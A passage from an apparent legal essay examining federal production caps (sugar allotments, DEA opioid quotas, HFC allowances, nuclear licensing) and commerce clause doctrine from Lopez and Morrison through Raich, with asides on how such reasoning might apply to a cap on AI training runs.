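Sugar is still under a federal limit. The government supports its price with nonrecourse loans, as it did for wheat, but lends to beet and cane processors rather than farmers. For the 2025 crop, the loan rates are 24.00 cents a pound for raw cane sugar and 32.77 cents for refined beet sugar, after an increase that the Department of Agriculture (USDA 2025) called the first meaningful one in 40 years.

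The Secretary of Agriculture limits how much sugar processors may sell for food, to avoid having to take over sugar they forfeit on these loans. He must estimate consumption by 1 August each year, through the 2031 crop year, according to Counsel Stack's *Flexible marketing allotments for sugar*. He then sets a national total under a formula in the U.S. Code's *Establishment of flexible marketing allotments*. The total must be low enough to keep prices above the level at which processors would forfeit their sugar, but at least 85 per cent of the sugar he expects Americans to eat.

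For fiscal 2026, USDA's *Domestic Sugar Program* (2026) gives a total of 10,166,000 short tons. This is exactly 85 per cent of 11.96 million tons, which suggests that the department used the lowest total the law allowed. Beet processors received 54.35 per cent and cane processors 45.65 per cent:

- Beet: 10,166,000 × 0.5435 = 5,525,221 tons
- Cane: 10,166,000 × 0.4565 = 4,640,779 tons

The department then divided the beet share among seven companies and the cane share first among states and then among their processors. American Crystal Sugar, the largest beet processor, initially received 2,031,883 tons. In February 2026 the department took 204,443 tons from Southern Minnesota Beet Sugar Cooperative, more than a quarter of its allocation, and gave them to companies with more sugar to sell. It also moved 315,464 tons of cane allocation from Florida to Louisiana. USDA (2026) explained that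 these transfers, which were not penalties, shifted allocations from processors that could not use them to processors that could. The cap was therefore limiting only some companies.

A processor that has made too much sugar can store it, export it or sell it for most non-food uses. If it knowingly sells more than its allocation for food, it owes three times the market value of the excess. If the department cuts an allocation after the processor has sold more than the new amount, the excess comes off the next year's allocation. The allotments thus restrict marketing, as the tobacco quotas did in *Mulford*, and leave a processor free to produce as much as it can store. The department set new allotments for fiscal 2027 on 30 September 2026, as *USDA Announces Fiscal Year 2027 Sugar Loan Rates, Allotments and Marketing Allocations* (2026) reports.

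### Drug quotas

The federal limits on drugs apply to manufacture itself. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules. Schedule I contains drugs with no accepted medical use, such as heroin, and Schedule II contains medicines with a high potential for abuse, such as oxycodone. Under section 826 of title 21 of the U.S. Code, the Attorney General must decide each year how much of each drug in these two schedules manufacturers may make, and has delegated the job to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA).

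The total must cover estimated medical, scientific, research and industrial needs, lawful exports and reserve stocks. For five opioids, including oxycodone and fentanyl, the agency must also estimate how much people divert to illegal use and make appropriate reductions. If it raises the total for one of these opioids from the previous year, it must explain why the public health benefits clearly outweigh the risks.

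Each registered manufacturer then applies for a share. The agency considers how fast the company is selling or otherwise disposing of the drug, the company's stocks and production cycle, the availability of raw materials, and problems such as strikes. If the shares would add up to more than the national total, the agency reduces them all by the same proportion.

The rules on stocks show how an individual quota works. DEA's *Management of Quotas for Controlled Substances and List I Chemicals* (2023) allows a manufacturer enough for its expected disposals plus a reserve of 40 per cent, less what it already holds. If D is the expected disposal and I the inventory on hand, the quota is

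Q = 1.4D − I.

A company that expects to dispose of 1,000 kilograms and already holds 200 could therefore receive a quota of 1,200 kilograms. If its inventory rose above 550 kilograms, or 55 per cent of expected disposals, the agency would suspend the quota. If its inventory fell below 300 kilograms, the company could request a larger quota.

Manufacturing beyond a quota is unlawful. The statute is more lenient when the agency reduces a quota during the year. If a company that kept to its original quota has already made more than the new amount, the agency subtracts the excess from the company's next quota. The cap also covers drugs that are not yet on the market, because the agency issues a separate type of quota for product development.

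DEA's *Established Aggregate Production Quotas for Schedule I and II Controlled Substances* (2026) capped U.S. production for 2026 at 50,237,652 grams (about 50 tonnes) of oxycodone for sale and 150 grams of heroin. Many other Schedule I drugs have caps of 25 or 30 grams, and the cap for any unlisted Schedule I or II drug is zero.

The oxycodone total was more than 6 per cent lower than in 2025, according to *DEA Cuts Oxycodone Supply, But Raises Production of Morphine in Surprise Move* (Anson, 2026), an article on a news site for people with chronic pain. The agency received 5,044 comments on its proposal, many from patients who said they could not fill legitimate prescriptions. It replied that manufacturing and supply chain problems also cause shortages, and that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) listed no national shortage of oxycodone or hydrocodone. Commenters also pointed to injectable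 opioids that the FDA did list as in shortage. The agency answered that injectables use less than 5 per cent of the relevant quotas, and that the totals would meet all legitimate needs in 2026.

That confidence proved misplaced for hydromorphone, a painkiller that hospitals use in surgery. Later in 2026, after shortages caused partly by a sharp rise in exports, the agency let manufacturers make more of it. Anson reports in *DEA Plans Minor Cuts in Opioid Supply in 2027* that the agency has proposed raising the hydromorphone total by 20.8 per cent for 2027 and cutting the oxycodone total by 0.81 per cent.

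A cap that an agency must recalculate every year can also come late. Under its 2023 rule, DEA should set the national totals by 1 September, and the statute requires it to issue individual manufacturing quotas by 1 December. DEA published the 2026 totals on 5 January 2026, and a company can need months to change its production schedule.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals and hydrofluorocarbons

Congress has also used caps to end production. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were once common in refrigerators and aerosol cans, and they destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. The United States joined the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to control them, and Congress set a timetable in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990. Each company could make up to 85 per cent of its 1986 output of CFCs in 1991, half in 1995 and 15 per cent by 1997, with production to stop in 2000. The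 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had power to move faster, and it ended most production after 1995, with exceptions for uses such as asthma inhalers.

Manufacturers replaced many of these chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone but trap far more heat than the same weight of carbon dioxide. The American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act of 2020 reduces HFC production and consumption in steps, with consumption defined as production plus imports minus exports.

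Congress set the percentages itself and defined the baseline from which to measure them. The baseline is average HFC output in 2011–2013, plus 15 per cent of 1989 output of an older family of refrigerants and 0.42 per cent of 1989 output of CFCs. Because HFCs differ greatly in how much heat they trap, the act converts every quantity into an "exchange value", which is in effect the weight of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. EPA calculated a production baseline of about 382.6 million tonnes on this scale, which gives the following limits:

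| Years | Share of baseline | Production limit (million tonnes, exchange value) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–2023 | 90% | 344.3 |
| 2024–2028 | 60% | 229.5 |
| 2029–2033 | 30% | 114.8 |
| 2034–2035 | 20% | 76.5 |
| 2036 onwards | 15% | 57.4 |

EPA divides the national limit into allowances, each good for one tonne of exchange value in one calendar year. For 2024 to 2028 it bases a company's share on the average of its three highest years between 2011 and 2019. Suppose that a company's average was one-tenth of the total for all producers. Leaving aside the allowances that EPA reserves for priority uses such as semiconductor manufacture, the company would receive 22.95 million production allowances a year. One tonne of HFC-134a, a common refrigerant in cars, has an exchange value of 1,430, so the company could make

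22,950,000 ÷ 1,430 ≈ 16,000 tonnes.

With the same share, it could make about 8,000 tonnes in 2029 and 4,000 in 2036. It could instead switch to HFC-32, which has an exchange value of 675, and make about 34,000 tonnes under its present allowances. Either way, it would need a matching number of consumption allowances. The company may also buy allowances from a competitor, but Congress required trades to reduce total production further, so the buyer receives fewer allowances than the seller gives up. Unused allowances expire at the end of the year.

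Under the AIM Act, a company may not exceed its HFC allowances and cover the excess later. EPA's rules make each excess kilogram a separate violation subject to civil penalties, and the agency can also withhold or revoke allowances. Congress exempted HFCs that a factory entirely consumes in making another chemical. Otherwise, the cap applies whether or not the company sells what it makes, so it covers HFCs made for the company's own cooling equipment. In this respect the AIM Act resembles the wheat quota more closely than the sugar allotments do.

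### Fissile material

Congress limits production of the material in nuclear weapons through licensing, without setting a national tonnage. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a monopoly, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to take part under licence. Nobody may possess "special nuclear material" (plutonium and certain forms of enriched uranium), or build or operate a facility that produces it, without a licence. The limit for a private party is therefore zero until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission grants a licence, which it must refuse to do if that would endanger national security or public health and safety. A wilful violation can bring a prison sentence of up to ten years, or life if the offender meant to injure the United States.

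The act also defines a production facility as equipment that the commission determines can make special nuclear material in amounts significant for national defence, or in a manner that affects public health and safety. A law requiring a licence for AI training runs above a compute threshold would have a similar structure, with the threshold serving as a proxy for danger.

Congress put its constitutional reasoning in the opening sections of the 1954 act. It found that the processing and use of nuclear material "affect interstate and foreign commerce and must be regulated in the national interest". It also found that because an accident at a nuclear facility might cause damage in other states, the need to protect against that damage places the facility's operation in interstate commerce. The first finding resembles the reasoning in a farm statute. The second relies on physical harm that crosses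 a state line, which a single facility could cause, so it doesn't depend on adding up small effects across a class.

### Commerce clause challenges

The Supreme Court came close to endorsing this second kind of reasoning in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981). Coal producers argued that federal rules on strip mining regulated local land use. The Court upheld the rules and agreed with lower courts that the commerce power covers air and water pollution and other environmental hazards "that may have effects in more than one State". The rules governed how companies mined and restored the land and did not limit how much coal they produced, but *Hodel* is better support than *Wickard* for a cap meant to prevent harm, because its reasoning does not require Congress to be managing a price.

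Apart from the crop quota cases, no well-known decision addresses whether any of these production limits exceeds the commerce power. The Court has upheld the drug statute's ban on home-grown marijuana, but that case did not concern manufacturing quotas. Opponents of the HFC allowances have sued, arguing that Congress unconstitutionally delegated lawmaking power to EPA.

The lack of litigation is some evidence that the caps are secure, since drug and chemical companies can afford good lawyers and a company whose quota was too small could gain a great deal from a successful challenge. But it does not show that a court would reject such a challenge, and companies may have other reasons not to sue. Those in these industries generally sell across state lines, so they could not claim, as Filburn did, that their production was local. Many also benefit from the limits. Sugar processors get higher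 prices, and an established HFC manufacturer receives free allowances that protect it from new competitors.

Some of the caps may also rest on powers other than the commerce power. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920) the Court held that Congress may pass laws to carry out a valid treaty even if it could not have passed them without the treaty. The government could defend its limits on narcotics and CFCs on that basis, since international agreements cover both. It could defend nuclear licensing under its national defence powers.

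The AIM Act is harder to explain this way, because Congress passed it in December 2020 and the Senate did not approve the Kigali Amendment, which added HFCs to the Montreal Protocol, until September 2022. Before that approval, the commerce clause was the natural basis for the act, so it is the clearest recent example of Congress using that power to cap production of something because it is harmful.

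## The limit to economic activity: Lopez and Morrison

The federal limits on sugar, opioids and refrigerants all apply to businesses that make or sell a product. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down, by five votes to four, a federal criminal law that had no connection with any business. It was the first time since *Carter Coal* in 1936 that the Court had found a federal rule on private conduct beyond the commerce power. *Lopez* and *United States v. Morrison* (2000) left *Wickard* standing but largely limited its method of adding up small effects to cases where the regulated activity is economic. Anyone defending a production cap under *Wickard* therefore has to show that the activity it limits is economic.

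### The gun-possession law

On 10 March 1992 Alfonso Lopez, a senior at Edison High School in San Antonio, Texas, brought a concealed .38-calibre handgun and five bullets to school. School officials confronted him after an anonymous tip, and he admitted having the gun. Texas charged him under its own law but dropped the case the next day, after federal agents charged him under the Gun-Free School Zones Act of 1990. That act made it a crime to knowingly possess a gun on school grounds or within 1,000 feet of them. A federal judge sentenced him to six months in prison, but a court of appeals reversed the conviction.

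Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the majority, sorted the Court's earlier decisions into three categories of things that Congress may regulate:

- **Channels of interstate commerce**, the routes by which goods and people move between states. The shipping ban in *Darby* is an example.
- **Instrumentalities of interstate commerce**, such as railroads and aircraft, together with people and things in interstate commerce. Congress may protect these even from purely local threats, as it did in *Shreveport*.
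- **Activities that substantially affect interstate commerce**, such as growing wheat in *Wickard*.

Some earlier opinions had required only that an activity "affect" commerce, but Rehnquist required that it "substantially affect" commerce. The gun law did not regulate shipping or protect a railroad, so the government had to defend it under the substantial effects test.

### Four considerations

Rehnquist weighed four considerations in applying that test, although he listed them only in *Morrison*. The most important is whether the regulated activity is economic. He thought that possessing a gun near a school had nothing to do with any sort of economic enterprise, however broadly one defined it. According to the court of appeals, Lopez expected $40 for delivering the gun to someone else, but Rehnquist looked at what the statute prohibited, and it applied equally to a student who carried a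 gun out of fear. He added that the ban was not an essential part of a larger regulation of economic activity that would fail without it. The government later defended the federal ban on home-grown marijuana by arguing that it was part of such a larger scheme.

The Court also found that the 1990 act had no jurisdictional element, meaning words that require prosecutors to prove a link to interstate commerce in each case. In *United States v. Bass* (1971), it had interpreted a ban on gun possession by felons to require such a link, and had set aside a conviction because prosecutors had not proved one.

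Congress need not make findings about an activity's effect on interstate commerce, but they can help a court recognise an effect that is not obvious. In Lopez, the government conceded that neither the act nor its legislative history contained findings on how guns near schools affected interstate commerce. Congress added some in 1994, but the government's lawyer told the justices that he was not relying on them as a substitute for findings made when the act was passed.

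Finally, Rehnquist considered how long the causal chain was between the activity and interstate commerce. The government argued that guns in schools lead to violent crime, which raises insurance costs across the country and discourages people from travelling to places they think unsafe. It also argued that guns disrupt teaching, which leaves students less productive as workers. Rehnquist replied that the same reasoning would let Congress regulate marriage, divorce and child custody, or impose a national school curriculum, and that he could hardly think of any individual activity it would not cover. To accept it, he wrote, the Court would have to "pile inference upon inference" until the commerce power became a general police power.

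### How the majority kept Wickard

Rehnquist called *Wickard* "perhaps the most far reaching example" of federal power over local activity, but he did not question the result. He distinguished the case because Filburn's activity was economic, citing Filburn's sales and livestock and the act's aim of controlling the wheat market.

Rehnquist's reading of *Wickard* was new. In his dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer quoted Jackson's words "whatever its nature" against the majority, and he was right about what Jackson wrote. But Rehnquist's reading is consistent with what *Wickard* decided, and it supplies the kind of condition Jackson left out. It also helps defenders of production caps. Rehnquist wrote that the cases follow a clear pattern, in which the Court will uphold a law regulating economic activity if that activity substantially affects interstate commerce.

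Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote a concurrence, which Justice Sandra Day O'Connor joined. The majority depended on their votes, so their reservations matter. Kennedy wrote that the history of the commerce clause gave him "some pause" about striking down the act. He thought the old line between manufacture and commerce had shown how imprecise such boundaries are. He also argued that the legal system has an immense stake in keeping commerce clause doctrine stable. In his view, precedent prevents the Court from returning to an idea of commerce suited only to the eighteenth century, and Congress may legislate on the assumption that the country is a single market. That reasoning would leave the limits on crops, drugs and refrigerants in place.

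Kennedy voted to strike down the gun law because neither the people it covered, nor their conduct, nor the design of the statute was commercial. He wrote that when Congress reaches that far beyond commerce, courts should at least ask whether it is intruding on an area of traditional state concern. Education is such an area, and more than 40 states already had laws against guns on or near school grounds.

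### Breyer's chain

Breyer's dissent, which three other justices joined, applied the rational basis standard. He built the connection between guns near schools and interstate commerce in three steps:

1. Guns were common in schools. Reports indicated that 4 per cent of high school students, and 6 per cent of those in inner cities, carried a gun to school at least occasionally. Among urban high school students, 12 per cent had had guns fired at them.
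2. Violence interfered with learning. Victims did worse in their studies, and researchers linked school violence to dropping out.
3. Poor schooling harmed the economy. Scholars attributed nearly a quarter of American economic growth in the early twentieth century to increased schooling, and many firms chose where to locate according to the education of local workers.

Breyer added that Congress could even regard schooling as commercial. Primary and secondary schools spent $230 billion in 1990, about 4 per cent of gross domestic product.

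The majority did not dispute these figures. Breyer thought the commerce power depends on the size of the effect, but Rehnquist thought even a large effect was not enough if accepting it would leave the states with nothing that they alone could regulate. Rehnquist's reasoning revives part of Justice Sutherland's argument in *Carter Coal* that the way a cause operates matters more than its magnitude, although Rehnquist applied it to noneconomic conduct and Sutherland to coal mining. Justice David Souter, in a separate dissent, thought the line between commercial and noncommercial activity looked much like the old one between direct and indirect effects.

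Breyer's argument was weakest on limits. Rehnquist complained that Breyer could not name any activity that the states may regulate but Congress may not. Breyer answered that social institutions other than schools might have a weaker link to the national economy, but that answer puts no activity beyond Congress's reach. He did have a good objection to the majority's distinction between commercial and noncommercial activity. If two local activities have the same effect on interstate commerce, it is hard to see why Congress should be able to regulate only the commercial one. Rehnquist accepted that the distinction would cause some legal uncertainty, but replied that any enforceable limit on a power listed in the Constitution will do so.

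In 1996, the year after *Lopez*, Congress passed the ban again with a jurisdictional element, which limits the ban to guns that have moved in or otherwise affect interstate commerce. Most guns have crossed a state line, so the new version prohibits nearly everything the old one did.

### Morrison and the refusal to add up

A challenge to the Violence Against Women Act of 1994 tested whether better evidence would have led the Supreme Court to uphold the gun law. The Act allowed victims of gender-motivated violence to sue their attackers for damages in federal court. According to Princeton University's edited version of the case, Christy Brzonkala, a former student at a state university, used the Act after accusing two student athletes of sexually assaulting her. She thought the university had not disciplined them adequately, and sued both the athletes and university officials.

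This time Congress had held hearings over four years and made extensive findings that gender-motivated violence discouraged women from travelling and from taking jobs in interstate business, raised medical costs and reduced national productivity. Souter, dissenting again, cited estimates that domestic violence alone cost the country $5 billion to $10 billion a year.

The same five justices struck down the damages remedy in *US v Morrison*. Rehnquist acknowledged Congress's findings but held that they could not settle a constitutional question, which was for the courts to decide. The findings also relied on the kind of reasoning the Court had rejected in *Lopez*. If Congress could regulate these assaults because of their total cost, it could regulate any crime with a large nationwide effect on employment or production. It could also regulate family law, since the combined economic effect of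 marriage, divorce and childrearing is "undoubtedly significant". The Court therefore held that Congress may not regulate noneconomic, violent crime based solely on its aggregate effect on interstate commerce.

The majority did not deny that the combined effect was large, but it objected to adding up the effects of noneconomic violence at all. More evidence about the cost of each assault would therefore have made no difference. Rehnquist did not adopt a categorical rule against adding up the effects of noneconomic activity, but he observed that the Court had so far upheld federal laws on local activity under the substantial effects test only when the activity was economic.

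The test in *Morrison* concerns whether the activity that Congress regulates is economic. Congress's purpose need not be economic, so a cap is not suspect merely because Congress imposes it to prevent harm. Rehnquist's own list of economic cases in *Lopez* included *Hodel*, which concerned strip mining. Mining coal is economic activity even if Congress regulates it to protect a river, and the same is true of manufacturing refrigerants that warm the climate.

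The majority justified its decision as a protection for the states, yet 36 states had asked the Court to uphold the law and only one had opposed it. Rehnquist would answer that the Constitution sets the division of power and that states cannot waive it. Breyer objected in his own dissent, on more practical grounds, that the Court had not explained how to classify a street mugging, which is in one sense economic because the mugger does it for money.

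### The originalist objection to Wickard

Justice Clarence Thomas joined both majorities but thought they had not gone far enough. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Morrison* notes that he wrote separately there to urge the Court to reject the substantial effects test. His fuller opinion in *Lopez* argued that when the states ratified the Constitution, "commerce" meant buying, selling and bartering, along with transport for those purposes. Dictionaries of the period define it as trade or traffic, and Alexander Hamilton repeatedly treated commerce, agriculture and manufacturing as separate. The wording of the clause also suggests a narrow meaning. It lets Congress regulate commerce "with foreign Nations", and Thomas pointed out that this phrase fits trade but not manufacturing, such as assembling a car.

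Thomas's structural argument is harder to answer. The Constitution separately gives Congress power over bankruptcy, coinage, patents and post offices, all of which substantially affect interstate commerce. If the commerce clause already covered everything with such an effect, most of these separate powers would be unnecessary. The founders often said that farming and trade depended on each other, yet Hamilton assured readers of *The Federalist* that the supervision of agriculture would remain a local matter.

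Thomas also attacked the aggregation principle, which he called clever but without a stopping point. If possessing guns near schools did not substantially affect commerce but possessing weapons in general did, he argued, Congress could not single out the guns but could still reach them by banning all weapons. Jackson left this problem open in *Wickard* by not explaining how to choose the class of activities to aggregate.

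Randy Barnett, a law professor who later argued the home-grown marijuana case in the Supreme Court, examined how people used "commerce" in the Constitutional Convention, the state ratification debates and *The Federalist*. In *The Original Meaning of the Commerce Clause* (2001), he found that they consistently used it to mean trade or exchange, including transport, and did not use it for farming or manufacturing. Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2025), an advocacy group, made a similar argument to the Court in a brief on federal marijuana law. If this view is right, *Wickard* was wrongly decided, and Congress could not cap production under the commerce clause at all. Even the wheat Filburn grew for sale would have been outside its power until he sold it.

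Defenders of the modern cases dispute the history. The legal scholar Jack Balkin, for example, argues that in the eighteenth century "commerce" covered social interaction as well as trade. Marshall wrote in *Gibbons* that commerce is traffic but also "something more: it is intercourse". Breyer also relied on *Gibbons*, where Marshall stated that federal power extends to internal concerns that affect the states generally. Thomas replied that Marshall had excluded only commerce that does not affect other states, which does not imply that Congress may regulate everything that does affect them. His logic is right, but the passage about internal concerns fits Breyer's reading better than Thomas allowed.

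Even if commerce means only trade, as Barnett argues, the necessary and proper clause lets Congress adopt the means it needs to regulate trade, and those may include controlling production. The Court reasoned this way in *Darby* and *Wrightwood Dairy*. Thomas objects that this reading again makes the other listed powers unnecessary. His objection is strong against a rule that covers anything with an economic effect, but weaker against a limit on production that Congress needs to control the interstate market.

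The strongest practical reply is Kennedy's appeal to precedent. Congress has relied on *Wickard* and *Darby* for more than eighty years, and businesses have organised themselves around the resulting laws on wages, drugs, pollution and farming. Thomas conceded in *Lopez* that it might be too late to "wipe the slate clean". The considerable evidence about the word "commerce" has not persuaded a majority of the Court to abandon the substantial effects test.

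### Taylor and the Corporate Transparency Act

*Taylor v. United States* (2016) partly answered Breyer's question about the mugger. David Taylor belonged to a Virginia gang that broke into the homes of suspected marijuana dealers but found little to steal. The Hobbs Act, the federal robbery statute, applies to robberies that affect any commerce over which the United States has jurisdiction. Taylor argued that the government had not shown that his robberies affected interstate commerce. The Court had already held that Congress may regulate the whole marijuana market, including sales within one state. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for seven justices, reasoned that someone who robs a dealer of drugs or drug money necessarily affects that commerce. Prosecutors therefore did not have to show that the dealer's marijuana came from another state.

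Alito distinguished *Morrison* because the Hobbs Act has a jurisdictional element and selling marijuana is plainly economic. He limited the holding to robbers who target drug dealers for their drugs or proceeds. Only Thomas dissented. The decision shows that a violent crime can fall within the commerce power if it interferes with a market that Congress may regulate.

The litigation over the Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in January 2021, concerned activity that was much harder to classify as economic or noneconomic. The act required most small companies to tell the Treasury Department who owned or controlled them, to expose money laundering. In March 2024 a federal judge in Alabama held that Congress had no power to pass it. The act covered a company because it had filed formation papers with a state, even if it never did any business, and he did not regard filing papers as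 commercial. He suggested that Congress could have avoided the constitutional problem by applying the act to companies once they engaged in commerce.

A judge in Texas then blocked the act nationwide. The Supreme Court lifted that order in January 2025 while the appeal continued, without deciding the commerce question. In December 2025 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Alabama, reversed the 2024 decision and upheld the act as a regulation of economic activity. The Treasury had already exempted American companies from reporting, so the ruling had little immediate effect on them. But it suggests that a court can uphold a statute that lacks a jurisdictional element if it accepts that the regulated activity is economic.

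### Thomas's concurrence in Hemani

Thomas returned to the subject in *United States v. Hemani*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided on 18 June 2026. The government had prosecuted Ali Hemani, a Texan who used marijuana about every other day, for keeping a gun at home. Federal law prohibits several classes of people, including unlawful drug users, from possessing guns "in or affecting commerce". The justices all agreed that the prosecution violated the Second Amendment, which protects the right to keep and bear arms. Thomas joined the majority opinion and added in a solo concurrence that the statute also appears to exceed the commerce power.

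Prosecutors can satisfy the statute's jurisdictional element by proving that the gun once crossed a state line. Jacob Sullum points out in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that this would have been easy in Hemani's case, because his Glock pistol came from either Austria or the state of Georgia. Thomas cited a more extreme example from 2025, in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a North Carolina man for possessing a gun made in North Carolina. Someone else had taken the gun to another state and back.

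Thomas argued that the law fits none of the three categories from *Lopez*. It does not regulate the channels of commerce, because it punishes possession long after the gun's journey has ended. It does not protect instrumentalities or goods in transit, because prosecutors need not show any risk to shipping or trade. And keeping a gun at home is not economic activity, so under *Morrison* the government cannot rely on the combined effect of gun violence. A jurisdictional element helps only if it ensures that the defendant's own conduct affects commerce, and proof of the gun's earlier journey does not. Congress could add a similar element to almost any bill, including one on AI training, but on Thomas's view it would not make up for a missing connection to commerce.

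According to the Dorf on Law blog post *Rare Unanimity of Result in a SCOTUS Second Amendment Case* (2026), Thomas mostly relied on original meaning when he made this point before, but now also argues from the Court's existing cases. That could make the argument more useful to lower-court judges, who must follow those cases whatever they think of the history. But the parties in *Hemani* had not raised the commerce issue, and Thomas acknowledged that nobody had won relief in the Supreme Court on a commerce clause challenge for 26 years. Root, in *On Marijuana and Guns, Clarence Thomas Still Wants To Limit Federal Power*, agrees with Thomas about the Constitution but does not expect him to prevail soon, since Thomas is still waging much the same "lonely crusade" as two decades ago.

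Even if the Court adopted Thomas's reading of its precedents, most production caps would probably survive. He distinguished the gun law from laws that regulate local activity to keep it from undercutting control of an interstate market, and a cap on a traded commodity can be such a law. Only his argument from original meaning would defeat these caps.

### Five examples

The decisions suggest how a court would classify some familiar kinds of conduct:

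- **Growing wheat to feed one's own cows is economic.** The farmer is producing a commodity and using it in a business, and the *Lopez* majority accepted *Wickard* for this reason.
- **Lending money and threatening borrowers who do not repay is economic.** The threats are violent, but they enforce a credit transaction. Rehnquist listed *Perez v. United States* (1971), a case on local loan sharking, among the Court's economic cases.
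- **Carrying a gun past a school is noneconomic.** The person may have bought the gun or expect payment for carrying it, but a ban on possession applies without any transaction.
- **Assaulting a woman out of hostility to her sex is noneconomic.** The attack may cost her a job and her employer money, but under *Morrison* the cost of a crime does not make the crime economic.
- **Looking after one's own child at home is noneconomic.** It replaces paid childcare much as Filburn's wheat replaced purchased feed, so a pure substitution test would treat them alike. Rehnquist nevertheless used childrearing as an example of what Congress must not reach. The definition of economics that the Court later adopted in the marijuana case, which refers to producing, distributing and consuming commodities, helps to explain the difference, because a parent's care is not a commodity.

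## Home production after Wickard: Raich and the home-distilling cases

In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court ruled six to three against people who, like Filburn, wanted to use a home-grown crop without selling any of it. Lopez's and Brzonkala's cases had not involved production. *Raich* is the strongest modern authority for a federal limit on what people make for themselves, and the decision that critics of the modern commerce power most want the Court to overrule. In 2026 a dispute about home-made whiskey gave those critics a chance to ask the Court to do so.

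### Six marijuana plants

California voters legalised medical marijuana in 1996. Diane Monson grew her own, and two caregivers grew it for Angel Raich free of charge. The federal Controlled Substances Act put marijuana in Schedule I, which made it a crime to grow or possess the drug outside approved research.

In August 2002, federal drug agents and local officers came to Monson's house. The local officers concluded that her six marijuana plants were legal under California law. According to SCOTUSblog, the county's district attorney told his federal counterpart that seizing them would be "wrong-headed, stupid, and high-handed". After a three-hour standoff, the federal agents cut the plants down while Monson read the state's marijuana law aloud.

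The two women brought an as-applied challenge, arguing only that the statute could not reach people who grew or used marijuana within one state, without buying or selling it, on a doctor's advice and with the state's permission. A federal appeals court agreed that this was a separate class of activity and was not commercial. Barnett, the originalist critic of *Wickard*, then argued their case before the Supreme Court.

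### Stevens's comparison with wheat

Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for five justices, including Kennedy, who had voted to strike down the laws in *Lopez* and *Morrison*. Stevens began with the similarity to *Wickard*. Like Filburn, Monson was growing a fungible (interchangeable) commodity that had an interstate market, though an illegal one. Jackson had worried that rising prices would draw home-grown wheat onto the market, and Stevens thought strong demand could likewise draw home-grown marijuana into the illegal trade.

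Jackson's other argument applies less well to marijuana. He reasoned that a farmer who uses his own wheat buys less, which undermined a programme meant to raise demand. A patient who grows her own marijuana also buys less, but Congress wanted to eliminate that market, so her lost purchases would serve its purpose. The comparison with wheat therefore depends mainly on the risk that some home-grown marijuana will enter the market.

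The women's lawyers pointed out three differences from *Wickard*. The wheat act exempted small farms, Filburn ran a commercial farm, and the parties in his case had agreed on figures showing that home use affected the price of wheat. Stevens answered that exempting small farms did not show that Congress lacked power over them. On the second point, he observed that Jackson had not treated the home-grown wheat as part of Filburn's business. On the third, he relied on findings in the drug statute that local production and possession contribute to the interstate trade. Stevens described Jackson's decision accurately, and his account somewhat weakens Rehnquist's reliance in *Lopez* on the fact that Filburn's farm was commercial.

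Stevens still had to show that growing marijuana for oneself is economic activity, since *Morrison* had largely confined the aggregation principle to such activity. He used a 1966 dictionary that defined economics as "the production, distribution, and consumption of commodities", a definition that does not require a sale. He added that banning the manufacture or possession of an article is a common and rational way to regulate trade in it. In his view, the gun law in *Lopez* and the assault remedy in *Morrison* were different because they did not regulate economic activity.

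The Court also deferred to Congress on the facts. Stevens wrote that the justices had to decide only whether Congress had a rational basis for thinking that home-grown medical marijuana substantially affects interstate commerce, not whether it does so "in fact". He concluded that Congress did, because home-grown marijuana is hard to tell from any other kind and some of it would probably be diverted to illegal sale. Congress had made no finding about medical growers in particular, and he did not require one.

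Stevens then refused to exempt the women's class from the statute. The drug act is what lawyers call a comprehensive scheme, a broad federal regulation of a market that exemptions for local activity would undercut. *Key Sections in Gonzales v. Raich*, a selection from the opinion on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, includes the central passage, where Stevens wrote that when Congress decides that the "total incidence" of a practice threatens a national market, "it may regulate the entire class". California's permission made no difference, because a state cannot reduce federal power by legalising what Congress has banned. *Raich* strengthened the rule from *Wirtz* that courts use the class Congress has defined, at least when someone asks for an exemption from a market-wide statute that is valid in general.

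### Scalia's route

Justice Antonin Scalia, who had also voted with the majority in *Lopez* and *Morrison*, agreed with the result but not the majority's reasoning. In his view, local activity that merely affects interstate commerce is not itself interstate commerce, so the power to regulate it also depends on the necessary and proper clause, which lets Congress regulate such activity to make its regulation of interstate commerce effective.

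Scalia argued in *Gonzales v. Raich* (edited version of the opinions on a Princeton University site) that the Necessary and Proper Clause lets Congress regulate "even noneconomic local activity" if doing so is a necessary part of a more general regulation of interstate commerce. The means must be reasonably adapted to a legitimate end. They must also be "proper", so Congress may not use them to override the sovereignty of the states. Scalia thought Congress's power to ban the interstate marijuana trade let it ban home growing too, because home-grown marijuana looks like any other and is "never more than an instant from the interstate market".

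Scalia's reasoning has a better foundation in the older cases than Stevens's dictionary definition does, since Stone reasoned similarly in *Darby* and *Wrightwood Dairy*. It also covers noneconomic activity, which Stevens's definition does not, but it applies only if Congress is regulating an interstate market and needs the local rule to do so. It would therefore be a poor fit for a statute that banned large AI training runs but did not regulate the sale of AI models. The statute's defenders would do better to argue that training is itself economic activity, as Stevens argued about growing marijuana.

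### The dissents

Justice O'Connor dissented, joined by Rehnquist and, for most of her opinion, by Thomas. She objected that the majority had given Congress an incentive to legislate as broadly as possible. A narrow ban on home-grown medical marijuana might have failed under *Lopez*, but the same ban survived as part of a statute covering dangerous drugs generally. She argued that, by the majority's logic, Congress could have saved the gun law in *Lopez* by banning gun possession everywhere instead of only near schools.

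O'Connor's objection holds where an interstate market plainly exists, as it does for most goods, because Congress can reach almost any home production of those goods by regulating the whole market. A defender of *Raich* can answer that the broad statute must itself be valid, and that broad statutes are harder to pass because they affect more people. The first point has some force, since a nationwide ban on possessing guns would need its own link to commerce, and Congress could not create one just by drafting the ban widely.

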